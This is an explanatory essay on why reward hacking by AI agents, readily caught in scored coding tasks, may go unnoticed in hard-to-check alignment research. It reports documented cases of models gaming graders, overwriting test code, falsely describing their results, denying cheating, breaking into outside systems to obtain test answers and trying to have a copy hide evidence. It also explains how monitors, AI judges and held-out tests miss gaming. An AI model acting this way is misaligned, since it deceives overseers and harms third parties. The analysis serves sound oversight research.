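# Why gaming caught in checkable machine-learning tasks may go undetected in alignment research

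## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming or gaming, happens when an AI system scores well on a task, or seems to succeed at it, in a way that the person who set the task did not intend. Researchers know it best from programming and machine-learning tasks, where a program can measure the result. AI companies now also use agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to do alignment research. This field tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The work often produces arguments or interpretations that no program can grade, and some researchers worry that gaming in it could go unnoticed.

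In one well-documented case of gaming, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor). The grading script compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer and timed the run. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3 submitted code that found the answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism the grader needed for accurate timing. The kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which no real kernel does, so the score alone was a reason to inspect the code.

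Now suppose a company asks a similar agent whether a language model internally represents that it is lying. The agent tries a dozen ways of reading the model's internal activity. One of them separates true statements from false ones on the examples the agent happened to pick, so the agent confidently reports that it has found the model's representation of honesty and leaves out the eleven failed attempts. The plots are clean, the explanation is plausible, and no number in the report is suspiciously good. Nobody has a list of what the model really represents as true to check the finding against.

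### The basic terms

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the outcome its author wanted. A student who copies homework does this. So did a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

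The height of that face was a proxy, something measured in place of what is wanted. Proxies are common in machine learning, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders: J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′). For example, an owner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but reward a robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner values the two rooms twice as much.

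Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, established independently of the work being judged. METR's grader had the ground truth in the kernel task. A checkable task has clear success criteria that a program or an agreed procedure can apply. A hard-to-check task is one that lacks such criteria and on which human judgement is also unreliable. Rules for recognising a bus in a photograph are difficult to write down, for example, but people recognise buses well, so a person can supervise the task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* and reserve the label "hard-to-supervise" for tasks on which people's verdicts are systematically flawed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds two practical signs that a task is very hard to check: experts often disagree about the answer, and checking the work may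 be hardly easier than doing it.

Agents can game a checkable task, as the kernel example shows. The check only makes gaming more likely to leave visible evidence.

Three kinds of output from alignment research are at issue:

- Conceptual arguments, such as a case for believing that a training method will still work on models far more capable than today's.
- Interpretability claims, which are statements about what goes on inside a model, for instance that a certain pattern of internal activity causes it to refuse requests.
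- Safety evaluations, meaning tests of whether a model behaves dangerously, together with the conclusions that people draw from them.

These areas differ in how hard they are to check. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a crisp metric improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they have little to rely on except thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker. Conceptual arguments about alignment belong in this last group. Interpretability and safety evaluation look more like normal science, since both involve experiments, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging experimental alignment work. The trouble in these two areas tends to come later, when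 someone has to decide what an experimental result means for the model's behaviour in the world.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People discovered the known cases of gaming because a hard measure, such as a runtime or a test result, exposed them.
2. Much alignment research has no such measure.
3. Agents that game checkable tasks will also game work that is hard to check.
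4. So gaming in alignment research may go unseen.

The premise about how gaming was discovered is a historical claim, and it needs to be stated somewhat less strictly because METR found some of its cases by having a second model read through what the first had done.

The premise about missing measures is well supported, though it does not cover the whole field. Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a model and see whether it does something harmful, which is unsafe if the model is dangerous. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the proxies reveal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably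 mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but notes that benchmarks can measure common failures.

The argument applies to the part of alignment research where results are hard to measure, and decisions about future models are likely to depend on that part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, the technical report on the same work, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) list deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as failures that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly distinguishes resistance to jailbreaks, which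 can be scored, from whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is much harder to score.

The premise that the tendency carries over is the least certain of the three, but one reason to expect it is that training rewards whatever earns a high score. METR points out that when a judge gives the score instead of a program, the counterpart of exploiting the program is convincing the judge. Krakovna and colleagues describe an early example that involved no language, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator believed it was grasping the object. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models ordinary instructions that did not invite cheating. They found gaming in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9%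 on tasks that called for a specific working program. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to appear to finish.

The tendency to game tasks varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game tasks more often. All these rates could be measured only because someone was able to check the work, so applying them to conceptual research is an extrapolation.

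METR compared capabilities research with alignment research in June 2025. It judged the cheating it had seen fairly harmless in itself, because the shortcuts were obvious and o3 described them openly. It wrote that such behaviour would most plausibly cause direct problems in use by making alignment research harder to automate. Capabilities research has more reliable measures of success than alignment research, such as the loss of a new architecture (its error at prediction) or the runtime of a kernel. Gaming might therefore hold back the automation of safety work while capabilities work continues to be automated. This would matter a great deal to anyone who hopes that AI labour will solve the safety problems of more powerful models before those models arrive.

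*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the same worry about the work AIs produce, suggesting that AIs working on alignment might favour solutions that look promising over solutions that work. In April 2026, Redwood Research judged that the loss was only modestly larger for safety work than for capabilities work. It expected the gap to widen as companies fix the forms of the problem that cost them money.

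### How often gaming happens and how often anyone catches it

The argument depends on distinguishing the gaming rate from the detection rate. The gaming rate is the share of outputs that agents game. The detection rate is the share of gamed outputs that someone recognises as such. Leaving aside false alarms, the number of detected cases is the number of outputs multiplied by both rates.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs in each of two fields and game 20% of them in both. The fields differ only in how good people are at noticing the gaming.

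| | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Cases that surface | 180 | 10 |
| Gamed outputs that nobody catches | 20 | 190 |
| Gamed share of the work that people accept | 2.4% | 19.2% |

A person who relies on accepted work is more likely to encounter gaming in the field on the right, where almost one accepted output in five is gamed, than in the field on the left, where about one in forty is. Counting only the known cases would suggest the opposite, because the field on the left has eighteen times as many.

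Ten known cases of gaming in 1,000 outputs could mean that agents game 1% of outputs and reviewers catch every case. They could also mean that agents game 20% and reviewers catch 5% of those cases, or that agents game every output and reviewers catch 1%. Without an independent estimate of the detection rate, the ten cases show only that agents gamed at least 1% of the outputs. Likewise, finding no cases in a field establishes only a lower bound of zero.

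The 90% is a reasonable guess for some programming work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found an AI judge highly effective at spotting gaming in unambiguous coding cases. Detection can be worse than that even when there is a score to check. METR ran two detection methods on the same set of runs, one that flagged suspiciously high scores and one that used an AI model to read the transcripts. Together they found five real cases, of which the high-score method missed two and the AI reader missed one. There may have been others that both missed. The 5% is purely an assumption, chosen to show what follows if detection is poor.

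One way to learn the true rates of gaming is to plant opportunities to cheat and have a program detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in a set of text games. The resulting count of gaming doesn't depend on a reader noticing it, so anyone could use it to test how much gaming a reader catches. It is harder to see how to do the same for a conceptual argument.

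Low counts can mislead experienced people too. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured near-zero cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in almost every environment of a new benchmark. On a quick read, the few runs the automatic grader had flagged looked like bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had falsely described its own solutions, claiming numbers that differed from those in its code. In this case, the reader had a flag to follow up and code to compare with the claims.

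Known cases may fall because the gaming rate has dropped or because the detection rate has. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor (a second AI model that watches for cheating) catches it, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Known cases would then fall while the gaming rate stayed the same.

### Gaming, honest error and sabotage

Sabotage is when an AI deliberately spoils safety research, or holds back good research, to further a hidden aim of its own. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. treat this as a separate danger. The argument here does not depend on it, because an agent can game a task without any plan beyond that task. Redwood Research describes agents that oversell unfinished work, and suspects that this comes more from habits left over from training than from any intent to sabotage.

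Honest error is harder to separate from gaming. An agent errs honestly when it attempts the task as intended and gets it wrong. To call a result gamed, a reviewer has to establish that it falls short of what the task required and that the agent reached its apparent success by a shortcut. In the kernel case, a reviewer could establish both from the code. In the imagined study of honesty, a reviewer could not establish the first, because nobody knows whether the finding is false. Even a reviewer who found the eleven missing attempts would have to decide whether the agent left them out as a shortcut or through carelessness, as a human scientist might.

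It can be hard to tell what counts as gaming even when code does the scoring. In one of METR's tasks, agents often tried to read the answers to a set of programming problems from files, although no answers were available. METR counted this as gaming, with some hesitation. In another task, the instructions allowed only a few operations from a software library, and models used forbidden ones. METR left that task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a better score or had forgotten it. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that there is no objective way to separate exploits from clever solutions. They fall on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion at the other.

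Asking the model does not reliably show whether it cheated either. When METR asked o3 whether its plan in the kernel task matched the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. But Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. We would expect a denial both from an honest model that made a mistake and from a model that cheated.

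It may make little difference to someone relying on a wrong result whether it came from an honest error or from gaming, but the distinction matters more for whether such results will become rarer. Honest errors should become less common as models get better at research, but gaming may not, because a more capable agent may also be better at producing work that looks right. Redwood Research's impression is that in hard-to-check areas, the apparent quality of AI output has been improving faster than its real quality.

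## How known cases of gaming were found

The argument's first premise is that people discovered the known cases of gaming because a hard measure exposed them. Usually someone first becomes suspicious, and then further evidence settles whether the agent gamed the task. A strange score can raise suspicion without settling the question, and in several well-known cases the score played no part.

### Cases where the score looked wrong

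METR published two other o3 cases alongside the kernel that returned the grader's own answer. In one, the grader compared o3's output with the correct result. o3 skipped the computation and submitted an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so the comparison always succeeded and the run took almost no time. In the other, o3 had to write code that solves programming-contest problems. It replaced the code that marks the solutions with a version that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program, which scored a perfect 1.0 for accuracy.

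METR does not say which of its detection methods first picked out each of these runs, but all three runs produced results that should make a reader suspicious. Reading the code and o3's own explanations confirmed the gaming. METR also tested whether clearer instructions would reduce gaming. On a task about speeding up a training script, o3 planned to game in 80% of 20 attempts, according to results that Rogero reprints. The rate was still 80% when the instructions told o3 not to cheat, and 95% when they told it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 attempts per instruction, the increase is only three runs and may be chance, but it seems unlikely that o3 simply misunderstood the task. METR knows of only one person who gamed its tasks in a similar way, although it paid people more for better scores.

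In one case, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, gaming made it into published results. In February 2025 the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. The system writes many kernels, keeps the fastest and combines them into new ones. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Sakana had already caught the system cheating by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown out the affected results before publishing the rest.

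Because Sakana had released more than 17,000 kernels, outsiders could test them, and they found a problem the company had missed. They could not confirm the claimed speeds. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) describes a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels and pointed to a flaw in the evaluation code. The system had used this flaw to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. By 24 February Sakana had admitted the problem, said the system could also find other exploits, and apologised. Its revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that passed the original checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

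The Sakana case only partly supports the premise. The hard measure was the company's headline result, and the company published it even though the number was very high. Others found the error because they could repeat the measurement on the same kernels.

Sakana had tested its system on KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford in which models write kernels to replace PyTorch operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes four common ways in which models game it:

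- The model writes no kernel of its own and calls an existing library function.
- The model writes a kernel but never uses it, and runs simpler code instead.
- The kernel does nothing, and the grader reads a piece of memory that still holds the correct answer from the reference run.
- The kernel does its work where the grader's clock does not measure it, so the runtime looks short.

The lab suggests comparing each runtime with the physical limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure is the minimum runtime, so if a kernel's reported time is below 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong.

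This test can expose a kernel that does nothing or avoids being timed. It would usually miss a kernel that calls a library function to do the work, because library functions run at physically possible speeds. Someone has to read the code to notice that. The lab strongly recommends inspecting high-scoring outputs even after running every automatic check, and warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes old ones, and are often harder to detect.

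### Cases that surfaced without a suspicious score

An agent can game a task and still submit a correct answer. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had an AI model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark. Rogero reports that the auditor judged 63% of the successful repairs to have come from finding a known fix rather than working one out. A copied fix passes the tests just as an original one does, so no one could tell them apart from the score.

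Other cases came to light through the damage they did. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and stopped an intruder in its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company could tell that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model it used. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking skill. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and were trying to get them.

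OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity. Neither company mentions following up on a high score. Hugging Face had seen an intrusion, but only OpenAI's investigation connected it to an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Rogero describes a related episode in which OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months. OpenAI learned of it when the system crashed.

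Such discoveries often come late. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its agents did things nobody had authorised, though not all of them were gaming. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model working on a research task got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag what the model had done.

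The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records. In the tests it reviewed, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A configuration mistake had left some of the test machines connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

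Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment, because the instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. They are borderline examples of gaming at best, but they show how much a search of logs can find. Anthropic identified all three within about a day of starting its review. It knew what to look for, and contact with the internet leaves a definite trace in a log, whereas an equivalent trace for a weak argument is hard to name.

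| Case | What the agent did | First sign of trouble | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, kernel | Returned the grader's own answer and disabled accurate timing | A runtime close to zero | The code and o3's explanation |
| o3, equality test | Submitted an object that counts as equal to anything | A runtime close to zero | The code and o3's explanation |
| o3, evaluator | Replaced the marking code with a version that always reports success | A perfect score from a trivial program | The code and o3's explanation |
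| Sakana's kernels | Avoided the correctness check | Speedups that outsiders could not confirm | Inspection of the kernels and the evaluation code |
| SWE-bench Pro | Looked up known fixes | An AI audit of the transcripts | The record of what the agent had retrieved |
| Hugging Face | Broke into outside systems for test solutions | Security teams noticed unusual activity | OpenAI's investigation |
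| Anthropic's hacking tests | Broke into real systems during an exercise | A search of old logs | The transcripts |

### What high scores and AI monitors each catch

METR used two methods to detect cheating by o3 because the tasks were scored in different ways. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, uses open-ended measures such as how fast a program runs, so METR inspected runs with unusually high scores. HCAST is a set of software tasks, many of them pass/fail, with a maximum score of 1. A gamed pass gets the same score as an honest one, so METR gave the outputs to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to report suspected cheating. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

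Even on RE-Bench, METR found only part of the gaming by looking at high scores. Those scores led it to three families of tasks, where it then read all of o3's runs and found far more cases. Many attempts at gaming had failed and so had not earned a high score.

METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, and Gabor and colleagues give it as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed in every run. METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have led o3 to consider doing so. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the two sets of tasks with different scaffolds (the software that lets a model take actions).

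Unequal detection may also explain some of the gap. METR read all the runs in three RE-Bench families but relied on a monitor it calls crude for HCAST. If the monitor caught only half of the gaming on HCAST, the true rate there would be 1.4% and the ratio would drop from 43 to about 22. For unequal detection to explain the whole gap, the monitor would have to have missed more than 97% of the gaming, which seems unlikely given METR's comparison of the two methods.

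That test used RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and found the five cases mentioned earlier. The monitor found four of them and the high-score method found three, including two that the monitor also found. These numbers can be used to make a rough guess at how many cases both methods missed.

Ecologists use a similar calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. If the first catch has n₁ animals, the second has n₂, and m animals are in both, the estimated population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

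In METR's test, the high-score method found three cases and the monitor found four, including two of the high-score method's three. This suggests that the monitor catches about two-thirds of all cases. If its four cases are two-thirds of the total, the estimated total is six (3 × 4 / 2). The two methods together found five, so about one case would remain undiscovered.

The estimate is very unstable because the sample is so small. If the two methods had still found three and four cases, but with only one case in common, the estimate would be 12. With three in common, it would be 4.

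The calculation also assumes that the two methods succeed and fail independently, which is doubtful because both may easily find blatant gaming and miss subtle gaming. If ten more cases had been too subtle for either method, the estimate would still have been six. The high-score method also has almost no chance of finding failed attempts at gaming. The result is best taken as an illustration of the method, and METR concludes only that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of gaming.

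Capture-recapture also requires someone to confirm that each flagged case is real, which METR's staff could do by reading code. In alignment research, two reviewers of a conceptual argument may flag different supposed flaws. If nobody can tell which flags are correct, the overlap between them is little help in estimating how many flaws remain.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators can also search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or while it acts. OpenAI does not normally show outsiders the full text, so METR arranged a pilot with the company. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier that takes in the task, the chain of thought and the model's final output, and estimates how likely they are to contain gaming. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had previously sent to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring results and 10 chosen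 at random from the rest.

METR read the chains of thought that the classifier flagged and confirmed that they contained reasoning about gaming. The text was terse, often without complete sentences, but people could follow it. It closely matched what o3 wrote openly in its output, so the pilot did not test whether the method works on a model that hides its intentions.

The pilot also could not show how much gaming the classifier had missed. If 1% of the 2,737 lower-scoring queries, or about 27, contained gaming, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 90% of the time. The pilot is good evidence that the classifier's highest-scoring flags were correct, but much weaker evidence about its detection rate.

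Models don't always write down a reason for gaming. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. In the remaining 28%, an investigator would have to rely on what the model did.

METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much a result can depend on catching gaming. METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from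 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not treat any of these as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. A researcher who doubts one measure of capability can often turn to another in this way, but has fewer alternatives when doubting an argument about future AI systems.

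METR also found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. It credited the company for not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But it repeated its warning that a fall in known cases could mean models had learned to evade detection. One reason for concern was that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

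### AI judges and held-out tests

EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, compares several ways of detecting gaming on the same work. It gives coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a workspace where cheating is easy, because the agents can read and edit the tests. The team held out up to 30% of each problem's tests, hiding them from the agents and running them only after the agents had finished. It also used software to detect changes to the test files, and AI judges to read each problem and the submitted code. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

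On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. The whole dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases of gaming, too few to rank the best judges.

Failing a held-out test was only a rough sign of gaming. Such tests should expose an agent that has copied the expected answers into its program, because those answers don't help with new inputs. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were gaming, and three were "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual input.

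Held-out tests missed other submissions. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed the held-out tests because the benchmark's test cases were not varied enough. In other runs, the agent copied in so few answers that it failed even the visible tests, so its submission looked like an ordinary failure. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little beyond the AI judges.

However, the team could count only the misses it knew about. It spot-checked some of the submissions that no method had flagged and assumed that the rest were honest. A gamed submission that every method and the spot checks missed would not be counted as a miss.

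Contest problems are also short and well defined, and Gabor and colleagues expect gaming to be harder to detect in large programs with more complex goals. They cite METR, which found gaming in 18 of 789 runs when it tested GPT-5. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. If those rates apply to the same 789 runs, the monitor caught 15 gamed runs and wrongly flagged about 35 honest ones. People would still have had to sort the flagged runs, most of them honest, even though the monitor was fairly accurate.

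GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster, found that passing the tests was weak evidence of honest work. Its detection system, HackDetector, gives GPT-5 the tests, the model's changes, a human expert's solution to the same problem and criteria for what counts as gaming. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the majority verdict stands. The system was tuned by checking hundreds of its detections by hand.

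On average, HackDetector classed about 30% of the models' solutions as gaming. About 18% of all attempts were gamed and still passed the correctness tests, so more than half of the gamed solutions passed. GSO also requires a solution to reach at least 95% of the expert's speedup, and under this stricter measure the share of gamed solutions that passed fell to between 1% and 5%. When the team adjusted its rankings for gaming, o3 fell from second place to sixth.

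One of GSO's examples shows why the expert's solution is useful to a judge. A data library can fetch rows much faster if the row numbers are consecutive, so the program first checks whether they are. The expert's version checks every number, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checked only the first, middle and last. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, it finds 0, 2 and 4, the same values it would find in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so it returns row 3 when the user asked for row 7. The tests missed this error because they contained no such list.

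GSO counts this as gaming, though a careless programmer might have written the same check in good faith. Either way, comparing the code's output with that of the expert's version on one well-chosen list is enough to prove that the code is wrong.

Newer work uses both hidden tests and AI judges more systematically. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents optimised programs over many steps while the researchers kept a separate set of more realistic tasks hidden. The public score improved but performance on the hidden tasks did not in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithms. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

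Held-out evaluation looks much more useful here than it did in EvilGenie, but the two projects counted different things. The newer figures include every gain that failed to carry over to the hidden tasks, and some of those gains may come from honest work tuned too closely to the public tests. A person would need to read the programs to tell such work apart from deliberate shortcuts.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in graders before anyone exploited them by accident. They told AI agents to pass 1,968 computing tasks without solving them, and the agents succeeded on 323, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The agents replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected ones, and the grader recorded an ordinary pass.

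An AI judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as gaming, and a manual check of 49 of the tasks found no false alarms. Because the researchers had told the agents to look for shortcuts, the 75% does not measure how often agents game such tasks unprompted. The 16% figure is more informative because it measures how many graders would accept gamed work.

Zhong and colleagues then built a system to repair the graders automatically. One AI agent attacks a grader, a second fixes the flaw that the attack exposed, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. On KernelBench, this cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On another benchmark, Terminal Bench, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The repair process needs a solution that everyone accepts as honest and correct. Standards for judging a conceptual argument would be much harder to repair this way, because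 people may not agree on which arguments should pass.

### Reading the work instead of the score

Several of the known cases of gaming were found by inspecting the work, not by hard measures. METR needed a monitor to find gaming on HCAST, and on RE-Bench it found most of its examples by reading runs whose scores were not suspicious. Cursor's auditor and HackDetector both found gaming in work that had passed its tests. Gaming also occurs outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some without coding, and found that all the models exploited flaws in the task specifications.

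A critic of the argument can reply that careful reading might catch gaming in alignment research too, since it caught so much in code. Reviewers would need full transcripts, a good AI judge and enough time, but not a runtime or a test score.

People had good reason to trust these readings because they could check them. When METR's monitor flagged a run, a person could read the program and see whether it did the work. Cursor's auditor had a record of the agent retrieving a fix. HackDetector had an expert's solution for comparison, and anyone who doubted its verdict could run the code on a new input. Researchers could measure each reader's accuracy to some degree, so they could improve its instructions or discard it if it was inaccurate. Impossible tasks provide a similar check because any pass must be gaming.

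EvilGenie provides limited evidence that clear standards matter when judging gaming. Nine of its problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. GPT-5 misjudged four of 18 submissions to these problems, compared with one of 290 submissions to the clear ones. Two of the four errors were missed cases of gaming, both on problems with an incorrect test. Gabor and colleagues point out that the judges could not see the tests, so code written to match a wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake.

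Eighteen submissions are too few to establish a general rule, and showing the judges the tests might have prevented both misses. But the same judge, reading the same kind of code, did much worse when it lacked a clear standard for what the code should do. Alignment research often has no such standard. METR expects trouble even with code, because recognising some cases already takes careful reading and knowledge of the task, and METR may lose confidence in its own manual reviews as models improve.

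People could confirm the known cases of gaming because the work contained facts they could check. Some gaming in alignment research can be detected for the same reason. If an agent invents a measurement or leaves failed experiments out of its report, a reviewer can check the report against the logs. Gaming on alignment tasks that have a score can be found in much the same way as gaming on a kernel task. Gaming is harder to detect when the logs are complete and every number is real, but the agent has chosen an interpretation because it sounds convincing.

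## Experiments on reviewers who do not have the answer

In ordinary work, nobody can count the gaming that reviewers miss, because a missed case looks like good work. Experimenters can count it by giving reviewers outputs that the experimenters already know to be wrong or gamed, and seeing how many the reviewers accept. The reviewers are then in roughly the position of someone reading alignment research, who has the work and its explanation but no answer key. No one can run this experiment on work that has no known answer, so running it on work with known answers is the nearest controlled substitute.

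### People judging answers against the clock

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. The models used in the experiment are very weak by current standards.

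The team used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether it was correct.

The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

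| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first reading setting, the reviewers' verdicts after RLHF were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reviewers don't seem to have tried less hard, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

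The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The trained model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the reviewers' own tests. In one example, its program fooled the reviewer despite passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

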